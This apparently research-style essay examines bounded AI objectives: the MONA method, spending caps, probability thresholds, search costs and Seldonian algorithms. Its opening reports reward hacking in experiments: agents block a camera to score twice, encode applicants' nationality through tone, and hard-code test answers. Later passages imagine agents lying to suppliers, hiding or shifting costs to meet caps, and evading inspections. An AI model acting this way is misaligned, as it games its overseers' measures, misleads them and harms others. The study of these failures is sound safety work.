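In the second environment, the same model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. The designers built the data so that nationality predicts the right answer every time, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. In the third, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice.

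| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher measured score, but worse code when checked against good tests | Lower measured score, but better code |
| Loan decisions | Scored higher than is possible without using nationality | Scored about as high as is possible without it |
| Camera Dropbox | Cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time | Never cheated, and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time |

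The loan model had learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

In all three environments, MONA agents had lower measured scores but did better on what the designers wanted. However, the designers built these environments so that the high-scoring long plan was a form of cheating, so the results cannot show what MONA loses when the high-scoring long plan is a good one. A fourth environment, in which pairs of agents bid in auctions, might have shown more, but the ordinary agents never settled on the collusion that would have earned them the most and ended up bidding much as the MONA agents did.

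MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. At the second step, the coding model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty for long code.

### How far approval can stretch

How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score equals the future reward an expert would earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval comes from a perfect player, the agent plays perfectly. An agent trained with MONA can therefore do better than one that imitates people, but it can't learn good plans that its overseer would mark down.

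Their example of such a plan is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, discussed this in a podcast interview with Filan (2025). Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the move was a weaker example than it seems, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. By contrast, some openings that programs have discovered make sense to people only after another ten moves. He suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval score and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. The experiment would measure how much playing strength would be lost in a game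 where long plans are legitimate.

Lindner hoped MONA would be good enough for work such as automating safety research, though he did not claim it could match the best that ordinary reinforcement learning might achieve with a good reward. He often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would not have thought of himself, so an AI trained on his approval might become a much better researcher than he is. This partly answers Mauricio, because nobody has to know in advance how to divide the problem as long as somebody can recognise a good next step.

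Designers can recover performance in two ways, both of which reduce safety. One is to lengthen the training horizon by a few steps. In Camera Dropbox, agents with a longer horizon did better when the approval scores were inaccurate, but with a long enough horizon they learned to block the camera. The other is to base approval on real or simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the decision, and they used the outcome as the approval score. The trained model again learned to hint at nationality.

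A later test suggests that good approval may be hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval scores with scores from simple models trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most of the results come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training could bring back the performance, the cheating or both.

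Farquhar and colleagues wanted MONA ready for systems whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could mostly still catch and correct.

### Who would choose a bounded system

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would be willing to build a bounded system, even one that performs well. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that users will not want an AI that is lazy about their requests, and that companies will not want one that is lazy about keeping users engaged or about thinking better. But users and companies may want different things. A user who asks for a train time is satisfied when the answer arrives, while a company that earns more from every extra hour of use has an open-ended objective. A user who writes "under $10,000" limits one errand but does not change the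 company's aims in training.

titotal replied to Mauricio that a safe system has to be competitive at pleasing AI developers, not just at a specific task, and that people have a strong incentive not to build machines that run amok and kill. Even a company that does not believe AI could end the world has to worry about lawsuits and regulation over smaller accidents. titotal thought most developers could be persuaded or forced to accept some constraints, provided these were not too onerous. This works best for harms that someone can trace to the company and that leave a court standing to hear the case. It also depends on the rules reaching every serious competitor, which is the coordination problem that Christiano hoped to keep small.

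Another reply is that most buyers have modest goals, so an AI that stops at a good result should have plenty of customers. Those buyers will still compare suppliers, though. A company that needs 1,000 sensors does not need the cheapest 1,000 available, but if two AI services both deliver them and one usually does so for $1,100 less, many buyers will choose that one without asking why it costs less.

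AIs may have wants of their own too, and some researchers worry that an AI whose preferences are already satisfied would try less hard.

A proposal called Bounded AI aims to avoid the contest by limiting what a system can do. Its central conjecture is that people can get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that are very strong in one domain and too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which removed a major obstacle in biology and cannot plan. The proposal's supporters hope that if enough such systems existed, the race to build general ones would lose much of its appeal.

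AlphaFold shows that this can happen in one domain. The proposal itself lists others where the useful skills are hard to separate from the dangerous ones, including medical research, psychotherapy and software that lives depend on. It also excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand the field well enough to set limits they could trust, though a bounded system might do some well-defined parts. This exclusion rules out much of the work Lindner most wants from MONA.

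One commenter objected that persuading the leading companies would not be enough, because many others will eventually be able to build powerful unbounded systems. On this view, bounded AI is useful mainly if it can do something decisive to stop them. titotal had accepted a similar point, that a safe AI is no help if somebody else builds an unsafe one first, and had suggested using heavily constrained AIs to hunt down dangerous ones early.

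Such a hunt has no natural end, because somebody could always start another project. Users could divide it into bounded jobs, such as inspecting a given list of data centres by the end of the month. But an AI in hiding could plan for years around a series of monthly inspections, and each month's inspectors would need to pass notes to the next.

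## How much a spending cap gives up

How badly a bounded system loses to an unbounded one depends partly on how much worse it does each task. For a spending cap, simple arithmetic limits that loss. Let c* be the cost of the cheapest plan that succeeds, and B the cap. If B is below c*, no plan qualifies and the task goes undone. Otherwise, an agent that succeeds within the cap pays something between c* and B, so

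0 ≤ shortfall ≤ B − c*.

If the cheapest plan costs $8,000, a $10,000 cap loses at most $2,000, while a $7,900 cap loses the whole job.

The person who sets the cap rarely knows c* exactly. Suppose they know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from $7,000 to $9,000, and they expect the agent to spend the full cap. With a $9,000 cap, the agent always succeeds and overpays by $1,000 on average. With an $8,000 cap, it overpays by only $500 on average when it succeeds, but it fails half the time.

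The best cap therefore depends on how much worse a failure is than doing the job at the lowest price. If that difference is F dollars, the expected loss is smallest when B = $7,000 + F, up to the $9,000 maximum. If the agent can ask for more money and the delay costs $500, the best cap is $7,500. If F is $2,000 or more, the best cap is $9,000.

In an established market, the range of prices can be narrow. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) lists the prices that 27 Chicago dealers asked for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959, which ran from $2,350 to $2,515. A buyer who set a cap at the highest price could overpay by at most $165, or 7% of the lowest price. The paper also lists bids for coal from $15.46 to $18.92 a ton, and a buyer who set the cap the same way could overpay by up to 22%. Nobody has such a list for a research project that has never been tried, and a guess at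 c* could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Doing the best possible for a fixed sum

People often fix the budget and leave the result open, as in "do the best you can for under $10,000". The agent gets no reward for saving money, so it will keep spending as long as another dollar improves the result at all.

To see what this costs, take a project in which spending B dollars produces a result worth

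V(B) = 20,000 × (1 − e^(−B/5000))

dollars to the user. The value rises quickly at first and then levels off towards $20,000. The user's net gain is V(B) − B.

| Amount spent | Value of the result | Net gain | Loss compared with the best budget | Value added by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $6,594 | $4,594 | 43% | $2.68 |
| $5,000 | $12,642 | $7,642 | 5% | $1.47 |
| $6,931 | $15,000 | $8,069 | 0% | $1.00 |
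| $10,000 | $17,293 | $7,293 | 10% | $0.54 |
| $20,000 | $19,634 | −$366 | 105% | $0.07 |

The best budget, B, is the one at which another dollar adds one dollar of value. The next dollar adds 4e^(−B/5000) dollars, which equals 1 when B is 5,000 × ln 4, or about $6,931.

Setting the budget $1,000 above or below this point loses only about $100, because those dollars are worth nearly the same spent or saved. This supports titotal's claim that bounds are cheap, provided the user has a rough idea of the right budget. A user who has no idea might choose $2,000 and lose almost half the gain, or choose $20,000 and end up worse off than with no project.

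The curve is invented, and its smoothness makes the loss from a cap look smaller than it can be. If a project produces nothing until the agent has spent $9,000, an $8,000 budget buys nothing.

### Shadow prices and weighted trade-offs

Economists call the last column of the table the shadow price of the budget, which is how much the best achievable result improves when the budget grows by one dollar. This user gains by raising the cap when the shadow price is above $1 and by lowering it when the shadow price is below $1. If an agent reported this figure, the user could correct a bad cap without knowing the whole curve.

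Designers can also replace the cap with a weighted trade-off. The agent then maximises V − λ × cost, where λ sets how much each dollar of cost counts against a plan. With λ at 1.47, it spends $5,000, just as it would under a $5,000 cap. *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) states that, in general, the problem must be convex for the two methods to match. In the budget example, that means each dollar buys less than the one before. The right weight is then the shadow price at the cap.

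Whatever the shape of the problem, a plan that scores highest under some weight is also the best plan for the amount it costs, because a plan that cost no more and produced more value would have scored higher. But some plans that are best for their cost do not score highest under any weight, so trying different weights does not always turn up the best plan under a given cap. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* makes both points.

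Projects that an agent must buy whole or not at all can cause this problem. Suppose it has three versions to choose from.

| Version | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Large | $8,000 | $18,000 |

Under a $6,000 cap, the agent picks the medium version, which no weight would lead it to choose. Below a weight of 2 the agent picks the large version, between 2 and 3 the small one, and above 3 it does nothing. At exactly 2, it could toss a coin between small and large. That would produce $12,000 of value on average, more than the medium version offers, at an average cost of $5,000. But half the time the agent would spend $8,000 and exceed the cap. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that, for all-or-nothing choices like these, weights can produce the best solution only if it is a corner of the region that the problem's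 linear equations define.

The epsilon-constraint method handles such cases. It keeps one quantity as the objective, turns the others into limits, and solves the problem once for each set of limits. With cost limits of $2,000, $5,000 and $8,000, it returns all three versions. As Ramirez and colleagues note, the method can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, meaning every plan that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

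"Do the best you can for under B" is a single round of this method. A user who is unsure of the budget can ask for the best plan at several caps before approving one. In this example, they would find that raising the cap from $6,000 to $8,000 adds $8,000 of value for $3,000 of extra spending.

A cap is also easier to set than a weight, because it is in the same units as the thing it limits. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of training a neural network with at least half of its connections removed. Finding a suitable weight took seven training runs, while a method that enforced the limit directly needed one. They add that lowering a weight can relax a requirement while looking like routine tuning, whereas raising a cap from $10,000 to $12,000 is obvious.

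The argument for hard limits covers non-negotiable requirements, and its proponents accept that weights may suit softer preferences better. Cost is often a soft preference. A company with a $10,000 cap might gladly pay $10,050 for a much better result, but an agent that obeys the cap will reject that option.

### When looking for a better price costs money

An agent usually has to search for its options, and searching takes time and money. Stigler's paper started the economic study of this problem. In his simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking two lowers the expected price to $2.25, and asking three lowers it to $2.125. Each extra quote saves less than the last, until another would cost more than it saves.

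*Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) shows that a job-seeker who pays for each wage offer should accept the first one above a critical value, set so that the cost of one more offer equals its expected gain. By the same reasoning, a buyer should accept the first price below a critical value.

For example, suppose prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $10,000 and each quote costs $100. If the agent accepts the first price under T, the price it pays averages (5,000 + T)/2, and it needs 5,000/(T − 5,000) quotes on average.

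| Accept the first price under | Average price paid | Average number of quotes | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,200 | $5,100 | 25 | $7,600 |
| $6,000 | $5,500 | 5 | $6,000 |
| $7,000 | $6,000 | 2.5 | $6,250 |
| $10,000 | $7,500 | 1 | $7,600 |

Holding out for a price under $5,200 costs as much as taking the first quote. An agent that took "the lowest possible price" literally would do far worse, because it would never stop asking for quotes as long as a slightly lower one could turn up.

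McCall's condition gives the best threshold. When the agent has an offer of T, the next quote has a (T − 5,000)/5,000 chance of beating it and, if it does, saves (T − 5,000)/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore (T − 5,000)²/10,000, which equals the $100 cost of a quote when T is $6,000. Stigler's buyers instead decide in advance how many sellers to ask. The best number here is six, for an average total of $6,314. The threshold does better because the agent can stop as soon as it gets a good price.

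The threshold beats "as cheaply as possible" only when that instruction is taken literally. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, state the general theorem that a threshold rule is optimal when each draw has a fixed cost and the searcher knows the distribution. An agent told to minimise its total cost, including the cost of quotes, would therefore adopt the $6,000 threshold on its own. An agent with a $7,000 threshold would spend $250 more on average, or about 4%.

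McMillan and Rothschild also show that a searcher becomes less picky as search gets more expensive. An AI agent may be able to get quotes almost for free, so it should be pickier. If a quote costs one cent, the best threshold falls to $5,010, and an agent that still accepts anything under $6,000 pays about $490 more than it has to. Settling for a good-enough price because of search costs seems sensible mainly when searching is slow or expensive.

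A buyer who underestimates prices can lose far more than one who overestimates them. McCall found that searchers who are too optimistic about their offers search for too long, while those who are too pessimistic stop too early. In this market, a buyer who thinks prices run from $6,000 to $11,000 will set a threshold of $7,000 and lose $250, but one who thinks they run from $4,000 to $9,000 will set it at $5,000 and never buy.

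A buyer can avoid that trap by learning from the quotes. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) analyses a buyer who updates their beliefs about prices after each quote and can go back to the lowest price seen so far. Under the paper's conditions for a simple stopping rule, the buyer's best threshold falls as they become more confident that prices are low. An optimistic buyer should therefore raise the threshold after a run of high quotes, but the agent can't do this if the user has fixed it in advance.

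Sellers may also differ in what their quotes cost and how their prices vary. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a searcher who must decide which of several different boxes to open next and when to stop. His solution gives each box its own critical value. Suppose the market also has one specialist who charges $225 for a quote and whose price is equally likely to be anywhere from $4,000 to $9,000. By McCall's condition, the specialist's critical price is $5,500, below the ordinary sellers' $6,000, so the agent should ask the specialist first despite the higher fee. It should accept an offer of $5,900, which is below the remaining sellers' critical price, and turn down one of $6,100, which is above it.

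### Costs outside the cap

A limit on the price does not limit total spending. An agent that keeps searching until it finds a price under $6,000 needs more than 20 quotes about 1.2% of the time, and then it spends over $2,000 on quotes alone. A user who wants a firm limit on total spending has to include search costs in it.

Money is also only one of the resources an agent can use up. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes tasks that an AI can accomplish with bounded effort and resources in general. If only money has a limit, the agent will use staff time, computing power and the company's goodwill whenever they help it stay under the cap. It might save $200 by buying cheap sensors that take the company's engineers 40 hours to test. The user can add a limit on staff hours, but the agent then has a reason to use more of whatever still has no limit.

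An agent can also push costs onto other people, and a tighter cap can make this worse. Suppose an honest plan costs the company $9,000, while another costs it $7,500 but leaves the supplier's workers with $3,000 of unpaid overtime. A $10,000 cap allows either plan, but an $8,000 cap allows only the second. Choosing the second plan saves the company $1,500 but raises the total cost to everyone from $9,000 to $10,500.

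*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an extreme example of an uncounted cost. The essay imagines a machine that brings about whatever future its user specifies, and gives a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses a regret button. A burning beam then kills the user before they can reach the button. That future still scores high because the button is never pressed, even though the user has something to regret. An agent with a spending cap could similarly stay under the cap by keeping a cost out of its accounts.

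### The pull to spend the whole budget

In the budget example, a $10,000 cap led to a 10% loss only because the agent spent the full amount. Human organisations also often spend their whole budget when they cannot keep unspent money.

In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Liebman and Mahoney studied purchasing by the US federal government, whose budgets expire at the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or almost 9% of the annual total. IT projects bought at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings.

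These results concern officials who risk losing unspent money, and an AI agent need not be in that position. A satisficer told to get the job done for under $10,000 gains nothing by spending more. An agent has a reason to spend more when doing so improves its score, or when its next budget depends on how much it spent last time. Language models' habits also affect spending. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with generous budgets bargained less, but in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained to bargain settled at $30 with a budget of $56.

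Sellers can also push spending up to the cap. McMillan and Rothschild retell an argument by the economist Peter Diamond about a product that costs every store $1 and is worth $2 to every buyer, where visiting a store costs the buyer something. The cheapest store can raise its price by a little less than the cost of a visit without losing customers, since going elsewhere would cost them more than they saved. The same reasoning applies at every price below $2, so all the stores end up charging $2, however many there are. If every buyer sent an agent with a firm cap of $1.50, the stores would all end up charging $1.50. A tight cap can therefore save buyers money, but if sellers know about a loose cap, they may charge the full amount.

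### Correcting the cap

One remedy for overspending is to credit the agent for what it saves. With a $10,000 cap and a score of V(B) − B, it would spend $6,931 and the user would lose nothing. But this again rewards the agent for hiding costs or shifting them to others. Designers can limit this by giving no extra credit for paying less than a price they know an honest seller would accept.

Another option is to let unspent money carry over, which Liebman and Mahoney also analyse for government agencies. This removes the rush to spend at the end of each period but weakens the cap. An agent that gets $10,000 a month and spends $7,000 will have saved $36,000 after a year, so it can spend $46,000 the next month. Anyone who relies on the cap for safety would also need to limit how much can carry over.

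Users who repeat a task can tighten the cap after each run. If c* is somewhere between $5,000 and $10,000 and never changes, a user can try the midpoint, see whether the agent succeeds, and keep halving the range. After six runs the range is about $80 wide, but any run whose cap is too low leaves the job unfinished.

Real prices move, however, so a cap based on the best seller's last price could easily be too low next time. Stigler compared sellers' prices at two times and found a rank correlation of 0.68 for eight coal bidders, 0.33 for 29 Chevrolet dealers and zero for Ford dealers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the sellers kept the same order from cheapest to most expensive.

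A user who repeatedly lowers the cap also ends up minimising spending in place of the agent. In the sensor market, if each new cap were set just below the last price paid, lying to the supplier would soon be the only plan that met it. An agent scored across several runs would instead have an incentive to overspend now so that the next cap stays high. The user can avoid forcing the agent to lie by checking how it achieved each saving before lowering the cap, and by not lowering the cap below the price of the cheapest plan they approve of. This takes human time, which should be counted as a drawback of using a cap.

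### Measuring the loss

Researchers could measure how much caps give up in practice by giving the same agent the same tasks under different instructions. One version would ask for the cheapest successful plan, and the others would set caps at various levels. The people choosing the caps should know only what ordinary users know, because the shortfall depends on how well they can guess c*. The researchers would then record how often each version succeeded and its total cost, including search, staff time and costs to other people.

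*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides much of what such a test needs. Its agents plan trips using software tools, each with a stated cost, and the researchers compare each agent's spending with the cheapest possible sequence. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, followed that sequence exactly in 95.5% of five-step tasks but in less than 75% of the hardest ones. All the tasks ask for the lowest cost, so adding versions with a spending cap would directly measure how much the cap gives up.

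The known minimum is not enough as a baseline, though, because an agent may not reach it even when told to. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online stores where exactly one product best met each request. The agents bought that product 78.6% of the time in neutral stores, but only 17.3% when the stores used methods such as sponsored listings and late-appearing fees. In stores that used these methods and had over 2,000 products, GPT-5.6 Sol never found the best one. In all 50 attempts, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought something that merely met the requirements.

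Such an agent would lose very little under a cap, since it already settles for an acceptable option. Suppose the cheapest plan costs $8,000, and the agent pays $8,900 when asked for the lowest price and $9,000 under a cap. The agent overpays by $1,000 under the cap, but only $100 of that is due to the cap. If a later model finds the $8,000 plan when asked for the lowest price but still pays $9,000 under the cap, the whole $1,000 will be due to the cap.

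## How much a probability threshold gives up

The loss from a probability threshold has a ceiling, as the loss from a spending cap does. Let p* be the best chance of success that any available plan offers, and Y the threshold. If Y is above p*, no plan qualifies. Otherwise an agent that meets the threshold succeeds with a probability between Y and p*, so

0 ≤ shortfall ≤ p* − Y.

A 95% threshold reduces the probability of success by at most five percentage points. That loss is small on a single cheap job, but it grows quickly when a project has many steps or an agent repeats the job thousands of times.

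### Chance constraints

Mathematicians have studied instructions of the form "with a probability of at least 95%" since the 1950s. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who helped to found the subject, called such a requirement a chance constraint. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), give the standard form. Choose the plan θ that minimises f(θ), subject to

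Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

W represents all the random factors, such as a supplier's delays, and g is positive when the plan fails. The permitted chance of failure is δ, which is 0.05 for a 95% threshold. If f is the cost, this is the instruction that led a maximiser to lie to the sensor supplier, because f is still open-ended.

Shops use chance constraints when they decide how much to stock. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the ideal in retailing as having goods available 90% to 95% of the time. Suppose weekly demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 100. A stock of 1,165 units is enough in 95% of weeks, 1,233 in 99% and 1,309 in 99.9%. No amount is certain to be enough, so a maximiser told to avoid running out would keep adding stock as long as it had money and space.

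The shop can do this calculation because it knows how demand varies. Most methods for solving chance-constrained problems need the distribution of W, or at least a set of distributions that includes the true one, and an agent on an unfamiliar task has neither.

### The price of each extra nine

The same pattern appears with repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt at a job costs $1,000 and has an independent 90% chance of success, and the agent must pay for all the attempts in advance.

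| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 points |
| 2 | 99% | 9 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 points |

Each additional nine in the probability of success, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs another $1,000. An agent with a 95% threshold can stop after two attempts, while one that maximises the probability keeps trying until it runs out of money.

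If success is worth $100,000, making two attempts is also best, because a third adds only $900 of expected value. If success is worth $10 million, making four is best. Stopping at two then saves $2,000 but gives up $99,000 of expected value, a net loss of about 1% of the value of success.

The threshold looks worse when the agent can see whether one attempt has worked before paying for the next. An agent limited to two attempts then makes 1.1 on average, and one with no limit makes 1.11, so the limit saves about $11 per job but lowers the success rate by one percentage point. In this case the only good reason for the limit is safety, since an agent that is never quite sure an attempt has worked may keep trying, like the broom in Soares's example.

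Attempts can also fail together. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a port strike that would stop every delivery. With two orders, the chance that at least one arrives is now 97%, which still meets a 95% threshold, but no number of orders can raise it above 98%. After a few orders, a maximiser would gain more by interfering with the strike than by placing another order.

### Long projects and repeated jobs

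Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which must work, and the agent accepts a 95% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance overall, each step needs about a 99.74% chance of success.

If the agent can repeat steps and each attempt has a 90% chance of success, two attempts per step give the whole project an 82% chance of success, and three give it 98%. Getting every step above 99.74% takes three attempts per step, or 60 in total. If the user applies the threshold to the whole project instead, the agent needs only two attempts at three of the steps and three at the rest, which reaches 95.4% with 57 attempts. The saving is modest here, but it would be larger if some steps were much more expensive to repeat than others.

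The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing, even if the failures are related. For example, 20 steps with a 0.25% risk each have a total risk of at most 5%.

An agent that does 1,000 separate jobs, each with a 95% chance of success, will fail at about 50 of them. A company may not mind 50 late parcels, but a hospital could not accept 50 wrong doses. If the only risk is a 5% chance that a factory all the jobs depend on will close, the average is still 50 failures, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 jobs fail together. Each job meets the threshold in both cases, so a user who cares about the difference has to set a limit on all the jobs together.

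### How bad the failures are

A probability threshold counts every failure the same, however large the loss. Users can correct this by limiting conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

| Plan | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Meets a 95% threshold | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | $1,000 | No | $1,000 |
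| F | 4% | $5,000 | Yes | $4,000 |
| G | 4% | $1,000,000 | Yes | $800,000 |

Plan G's worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which the company loses a million dollars and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is $800,000. A limit of $10,000 on this average rules out G and allows the other two plans. The probability threshold allows G and rules out E, the plan that does the least harm.

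For this purpose, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases has to be capped. Designers often put it into the score instead, and a maximiser would then never stop trying to lower it. Rare disasters are also hard to measure. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion adds $2 million to that average, but someone who tested the plan 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster.

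### Whose 95% it is

A user who asks for a 95% chance of success wants a plan that works 95% of the time. The agent can only go by its own estimate, and searching for a plan with a high estimate tends to find plans the agent has overrated.

Suppose an agent considers 100 plans, of which ten succeed 97% of the time and the other 90 succeed 80% of the time. It tries each plan 20 times in an accurate simulator and accepts those that work at least 19 times. On average, about nine of the good plans pass, along with six of the weak ones. If the agent picks an accepted plan at random, it gets a weak one about four times in ten, and its overall chance of success is about 90%. If all 100 plans were weak, about seven would still pass.

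A maximiser also overrates its choice, but it does better in this example. It picks a plan that worked all 20 times, and such plans are much more likely to be good, so its real chance of success is about 94%. The satisficer does worse because it treats 19 successes the same as 20.

The chance of accepting a bad plan can grow with the number of plans tested. If a test wrongly passes a bad plan 5% of the time and its errors are independent, at least one of 20 bad plans will pass 64% of the time. Thomas and colleagues point out that, in general, the chance of accepting a bad plan can be as high as the test's error rate, δ, times the number of plans, which is 100% in this example.

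### Algorithms that can decline

Thomas and colleagues avoid this by choosing one candidate first and then testing it on data not used to choose it. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines an unwanted behaviour and sets δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a solution with that behaviour. The algorithm then takes four steps.

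1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to test whether the candidate keeps within the user's limit.
4. It returns the candidate if the test gives enough confidence, and otherwise reports "no solution found".

If a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns from data D, the guarantee is

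Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability in this formula is over possible data sets. If people collected many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most a fraction δ of the runs would produce a solution that breaks the limit. The limit can itself be a probability. For example, a user might require 95% confidence that a tumour classifier misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours.

Showing with 95% confidence that a plan works at least 95% of the time takes a lot of testing. The simplest test requires 59 successes in a row, which a plan that works 95% of the time or less would achieve less than 5% of the time. But a plan that works 97% of the time passes this test only 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the user gets no solution even though the plan was good enough. Tests that allow some failures reject fewer good plans but need more trials.

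In one of Thomas and colleagues' simulations, the algorithms predicted the ability of job applicants without favouring either of two groups. The version with a strict guarantee needed data on about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time, while a version that relied on approximate statistics needed about 10,000. Both made larger errors than ordinary regression, because the most accurate predictions in this simulation were also unfair.

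The loss was much smaller on real data. Thomas and colleagues used the exam scores of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict whether their university grades would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms lost no significant accuracy, and they were the only ones tested that reliably stayed within all five fairness limits. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* later repeated the experiment with the approximate version and found the same pattern. The Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to reach its best accuracy, but it always stayed within the limits. Several limits were loose, however, and tighter ones could reduce accuracy more. One allowed the share of students predicted to get high grades to differ by 20 percentage points between men and women.

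A third test concerned insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its score penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Patients stayed on their original treatment until then, so the guarantee delayed any improvement.

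An algorithm that always declined would also satisfy the guarantee, so designers have to give refusals a low score. In an earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas and colleagues wrote that the approach suits tasks where people can fall back on an existing method, as the diabetes patients could, but may not work where someone has to make a new decision immediately. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that a Seldonian algorithm's guarantee covers the solutions it produces, and that the algorithm cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained. This is a serious limit for a company that rents its AI from a developer.

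### Learning what is good enough

The effects of the threshold described so far are mostly losses, but it can also save effort when an agent has to learn by experience which options are good. Researchers study this kind of learning with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know.

An agent seeking the best option can never entirely stop trying the others, since it may have misjudged them. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Lai and Robbins showed that, for algorithms that do well across many such problems, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices made.

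An agent with a threshold S needs only an option whose average reward is at least S. Its loss against the threshold is

Σ max(S − μ, 0),

where μ is the average reward of the option it picks each time. Rewards above S earn no credit, so the agent cannot make up for a bad choice with a very good one.

In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) distinguished settling for any option above a threshold from settling for being only, say, 95% sure that an option is above it. They showed that an agent that accepts some doubt can keep its total loss below a fixed limit, however long it runs. They also defined a version much closer to "at least Y%", in which each individual reward must reach a given level with at least a given probability. Their analysis assumes that the reward distributions never change, and their algorithms mainly cover normally distributed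 rewards with a known spread.

An agent that insists on certainty need not lose more and more over time if it knows the threshold, as Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner showed in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023). Reverdy and colleagues had earlier claimed that this loss was unavoidable, but their proof required the agent to find every option above the threshold, when one is enough.

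Their simplest algorithm tries every option once. After that, it picks the option with the highest average so far if that average reaches S, and otherwise picks at random. If the best option is strictly above S, the total loss against the threshold is at most

Σ (d + 2/d + 2d/m²),

where the sum covers the options below S, d is how far each one falls short, and m is how far the best option exceeds S.

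Suppose there are two options, one 0.1 above the threshold and one 0.1 below, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives a limit of 40.1, however many choices the agent makes. Lai and Robbins's result implies that an agent seeking the best option must in the long run try the worse one about 50 × ln T times in T choices. Its loss against the threshold therefore grows by about 11.5 every time the number of choices increases tenfold.

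Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied another rule, for rewards of 0 or 1. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

n × (E − R),

where n is how often it has tried the option, E is the option's average reward so far and R is the target. If no option has reached R, all the values are negative and the rule favours options with few trials. If several have reached it, the rule favours those with a long record.

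Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that the agent eventually settles on options above R, if there are any. They also found that its regret against the best option stays finite when R is halfway between the best and second-best options. They acknowledge that their proof of this uses approximations, though their simulations agree with it. With R set there, only the best option is good enough, but the user needs to know roughly how good the top two options are.

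### What a finite loss leaves out

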